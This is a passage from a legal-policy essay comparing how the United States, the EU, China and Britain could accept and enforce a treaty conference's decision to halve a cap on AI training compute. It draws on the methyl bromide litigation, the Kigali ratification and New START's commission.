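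Randolph's constitutional worry matters most for AI. If the decisions were law, he wrote, then Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany under which delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He thought nobody would say the delegates had changed American law. The court avoided ruling on the constitutional question by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

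An international lawyer noted a week later in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that this passage especially interested readers. The label "political" seems too broad because, as *Medellín* later showed, a decision can legally bind states even if no American court will enforce it. To decide the case, the D.C. Circuit needed only to find that American courts could not enforce the decision.

### Why adjustments might be different

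NRDC and the EPA agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on what happens when the parties tighten a limit through an adjustment. But the Clean Air Act explicitly includes "adjustments adopted by the Parties" in its definition of the Montreal Protocol, and another section requires the EPA to write a stricter rule if the parties speed up a schedule. A company that exceeds the new limit then breaks an EPA rule, not just an international decision.

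A company could still use Randolph's argument to challenge such a rule. If the EPA has to copy whatever figure the parties choose, the conference is arguably the real lawmaker. The government could answer that Congress approved the scheme and its purpose, the conference changes only numbers within it, and the agency takes public comments before it acts. No American court seems to have settled this. The government's answer looks stronger for a modest change than for one that would close down an industry.

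Congress can also withdraw its approval of future changes. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the protocol's as it stood on 21 October of that year. If the parties had later brought the deadline forward, the United States would have been obliged to phase out the chemical faster than Congress allowed the EPA to require.

### The Kigali vote

The parties had to use an amendment to add HFCs to the protocol in 2016. Several Republicans asked President Trump to submit it to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). President Biden submitted it in November 2021, and the Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed with 96 senators voting.

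The resolution of approval, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), declares that the amendment is "not self-executing", which means that courts cannot apply it without a statute. Congress had already passed one in December 2020, ordering the EPA to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent over fifteen years. Senator Shelley Moore Capito (2022), in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, reminded her colleagues that their environment committee had managed the development of this authority in the previous Congress. The EPA could therefore regulate companies almost two years before the Senate voted, and ratification changed little for those companies at home.

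The Senate also used the vote to pursue a dispute with China. It required the Secretary of State to propose that the parties stop classifying China as a developing country, a status that gives it later deadlines. The condition required only a proposal, so it did not delay ratification. Senators could attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, such as a demand for stricter checks on Chinese data centres.

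### New START's commission

Under Article XV of New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, amendments had to be ratified. But the two governments could change the treaty's protocol, which contained the detailed procedures, without ratification. They could do this through the Bilateral Consultative Commission if the change did not "affect substantive rights or obligations".

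The Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year in Geneva unless both sides agreed otherwise. A similar body under the earlier START treaty had agreed, for example, on how to confirm the size of parts of submarine missiles and on letting diplomats meet inspectors at the airport, according to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation.

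The commission also filled in figures that the treaty had left open. Article IX required the two countries to exchange telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, but left them to agree on the amount. They set it in documents such as the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012). This resembles the "agreement to agree" in the methyl bromide case, but it caused no similar trouble in court because the American government held the data and did not have to force a company to act.

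An AI treaty could give a commission the same power over reporting forms, inspection routines and methods of counting FLOP. Halving the training limit would clearly affect substantive rights, so it would fall outside that power. Even a change in counting method could fall outside it, since counting low-precision calculations at half weight would let developers do twice as many of them. New START's commission also depended on the treaty remaining in force, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*.

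### How the Senate closes these routes

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, but it did not leave the commission to judge the limits of its own power. The resolution, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), attached several restrictions:

- At least 15 days before the commission considered certain proposals, the President had to consult the two leading members of the Senate's foreign relations committee on whether the proposal was really an amendment.
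- Any new limit on missile defences would need the Senate's consent, even if the commission had agreed to it. The same applied to limits on testing or deploying long-range non-nuclear weapons.
- If Russia built missiles that launch from trains, the commission could work out how the treaty applied to them, but any significantly different duties would have to go back to the Senate.

The requirement to consult bound the President. The other two were "understandings", which the United States had to include in its instrument of ratification, so Russia knew about them before the treaty entered into force. The Senate also declared that any agreement to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" must be a treaty approved by two-thirds of senators. If a compute cap covered models trained for the armed forces, senators could cite that declaration against a President who sought approval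 by simple majorities in both houses instead.

For an AI treaty, the Senate might require its own consent to any cut in the training limit, or only to a cut below a stated floor. This works well in a two-party commission, where nothing passes without American agreement. But if a majority can outvote the United States, the new limit would still apply to it internationally without the Senate's consent, because a condition imposed on the President does not bind the other parties.

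The Senate could instead insist on a reservation exempting the United States from majority decisions, but the treaty might prohibit reservations. Or the Senate could order the President to give notice of withdrawal if the conference imposed a cut that senators had not approved. Other governments would then know that outvoting the United States might lead it to withdraw, which would restore much of the veto that majority voting was meant to remove.

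A condition can also require the government to use its vote. A single vote against an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention blocks it, so when the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required an American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote for or against each proposal.

### The European Union

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The Council, where national governments vote, authorises negotiations and signature, and later concludes the agreement. The European Parliament must consent to agreements in most fields where it shares the power to pass laws. It approved the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

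The EU has a shorter procedure for later decisions by a treaty's own bodies. Under Article 218(9), the Commission proposes a position and the Council adopts it before the treaty body takes any decision with legal effects. The Council usually needs the votes of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Parliament has a right to be informed but does not vote. The procedure does not cover changes to a treaty's institutional structure, such as its voting rules.

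European courts are more willing than American ones to apply such decisions. In *Sevince* (1990), a Turkish worker in the Netherlands relied on decisions by a council set up under an agreement with Turkey. The European Court of Justice held that national courts had to apply the provisions that were clear and unconditional. But Sevince was claiming a right against a government. A regulator would still need legislation creating the offence and the penalty before it could fine a company.

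Some agreements, known as "mixed" agreements, also need ratification by every member state because they cover matters that the EU does not control alone. This can take years. The EU signed its trade agreement with Canada in 2016 and has applied most of it provisionally since 2017, but several national parliaments had not ratified it by early 2025. The EU joined the AI convention without separate national ratifications. A training cap might require them, since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments could argue that a limit on the most powerful models is a national security matter.

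The Canadian agreement raised a worry like Randolph's in Europe. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court allowed the agreement to be applied provisionally only on certain conditions, including that decisions by its joint committee had enough democratic backing. The court suggested that EU governments could ensure this by agreeing unanimously on their positions for the committee. It rejected the main complaints in 2022. But if EU governments also required unanimity for an AI treaty, any one of them could stop the EU from supporting a lower limit.

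### China

Under China's 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify certain agreements, including political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's central government, can approve many of the others. A cap on frontier training would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

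The law is less clear about changes made by a later majority vote. Under Article 19, changes to a treaty should follow the procedure used to conclude it, with suitable adaptations. On a strict reading, the Standing Committee would have to approve a halved limit. But the committee would already have approved the clause allowing the vote, so the government could reasonably treat the change as carrying out a treaty already ratified. Whether the committee must approve the change matters less than it would in the United States, because the committee is very unlikely to defy the leadership. Its 2026 legislative plan requires it to refer major legislative questions to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

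China would not have to wait for a general AI law either, because the State Council can issue binding regulations without a vote in the legislature, and these can include heavy penalties. It controls ozone-depleting chemicals this way, under 2010 rules that it revised in December 2023 to cover HFCs. China's legislative plan, revised in April 2026, schedules 34 bills for review, none of them about AI. It lists legislation on the "healthy development" of AI only among preparatory projects, which officials are to study and draft for review if circumstances allow.

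### The United Kingdom

British ministers make treaties, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires them to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block a treaty indefinitely by repeating this vote, though it does not seem to have done so. If only the House of Lords votes against ratification, ministers can still ratify once they have explained why.

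The act does not apply to decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace part of it. Lowering a limit in an annex arguably amends the treaty. But the act restricts only ratification and similar formal steps, and a majority decision that binds automatically requires no such step. Britain could therefore be bound by the lower limit whether ministers voted for or against it, and Parliament would have no formal say.

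Parliament has more control over enforcement, because a treaty does not change British law without an act. But it can give up some of that control in advance. Since 2015 ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an international rule, including any later changes to it. When governments update the rule, British law changes the same day.

### Halving a compute limit

Suppose the United States, the EU, China and Britain all belong to a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the conference votes to halve the limit to 5 × 10²⁶. As under the ozone treaties, the change binds every party six months after notification. A company in each jurisdiction is planning a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

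| | To accept the lower limit | To enforce it against the company | Legislation needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing further, unless the Senate attached a condition | An agency writes a new rule after public comment | An act of Congress that caps training and tells the agency to follow the conference |
| EU | The Council adopts a position before the vote | The Commission changes the figure, unless Parliament or the Council objects | An EU regulation that caps training and lets the Commission update the figure |
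| China | The State Council probably approves it, perhaps with the Standing Committee | The State Council or a ministry changes the figure | A State Council regulation |
| Britain | Ministers decide how to vote | The figure changes automatically, or ministers make new regulations | An act of Parliament that caps training |

The American statute would be the hardest to obtain. No federal law lets an agency forbid a company from training a large model in its own data centre. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later President might enforce a reporting threshold similarly, but would need Congress to authorise a cap on the size of training runs.

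Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by copying the Clean Air Act. An agency would write the rule, and the statute would set a floor, such as 10²⁶ operations, below which the agency could not follow the conference. Congress could also write a schedule of cuts into the statute, so that the conference would decide only whether to depart from it.

The agency might still issue its rule too late. After the parties agreed on the methyl bromide exemptions in March 2004, the EPA took five months to propose its rule and four more to finish it. At that speed, the halved compute limit would bind the United States about three months before it bound the American company, which could start its run in the meantime. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, better methods would offset the halving in less than eight months, before the agency had finished. Congress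 could let the agency issue the rule immediately and take comments afterwards.

The EU already has a procedure for updating a compute threshold, but that threshold triggers lighter duties than a cap on training would. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission can change the threshold, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The act does not cap training. The EU's declaration to the Council of Europe on private companies covers those that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them, but does not mention training. A cap would need a new regulation, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Lawyers might also dispute whether the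 Commission could halve a cap on its own, since EU law lets it change only the "non-essential" parts of legislation.

China could probably act fastest, because the State Council could publish the new figure within the six months without waiting for a court or a legislature. It could also use that freedom to quietly exempt a favoured company. In the United States, an exemption might come to light through a lawsuit like NRDC's, although NRDC lost, and the EPA was still withholding the size of the methyl bromide stockpile when the court ruled. Other governments would therefore have more reason to insist on inspections in China and to ask the United States for a working statute.

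A treaty could require each state to show, when it ratifies, that its legislation already empowers a national authority to apply a lower limit on the day that limit takes effect. This would delay some ratifications, but the American experience with HFCs suggests that it can work. Legislatures would also have the hardest domestic argument at the start, when they can still refuse to join, rather than when a company is about to begin a prohibited training run.
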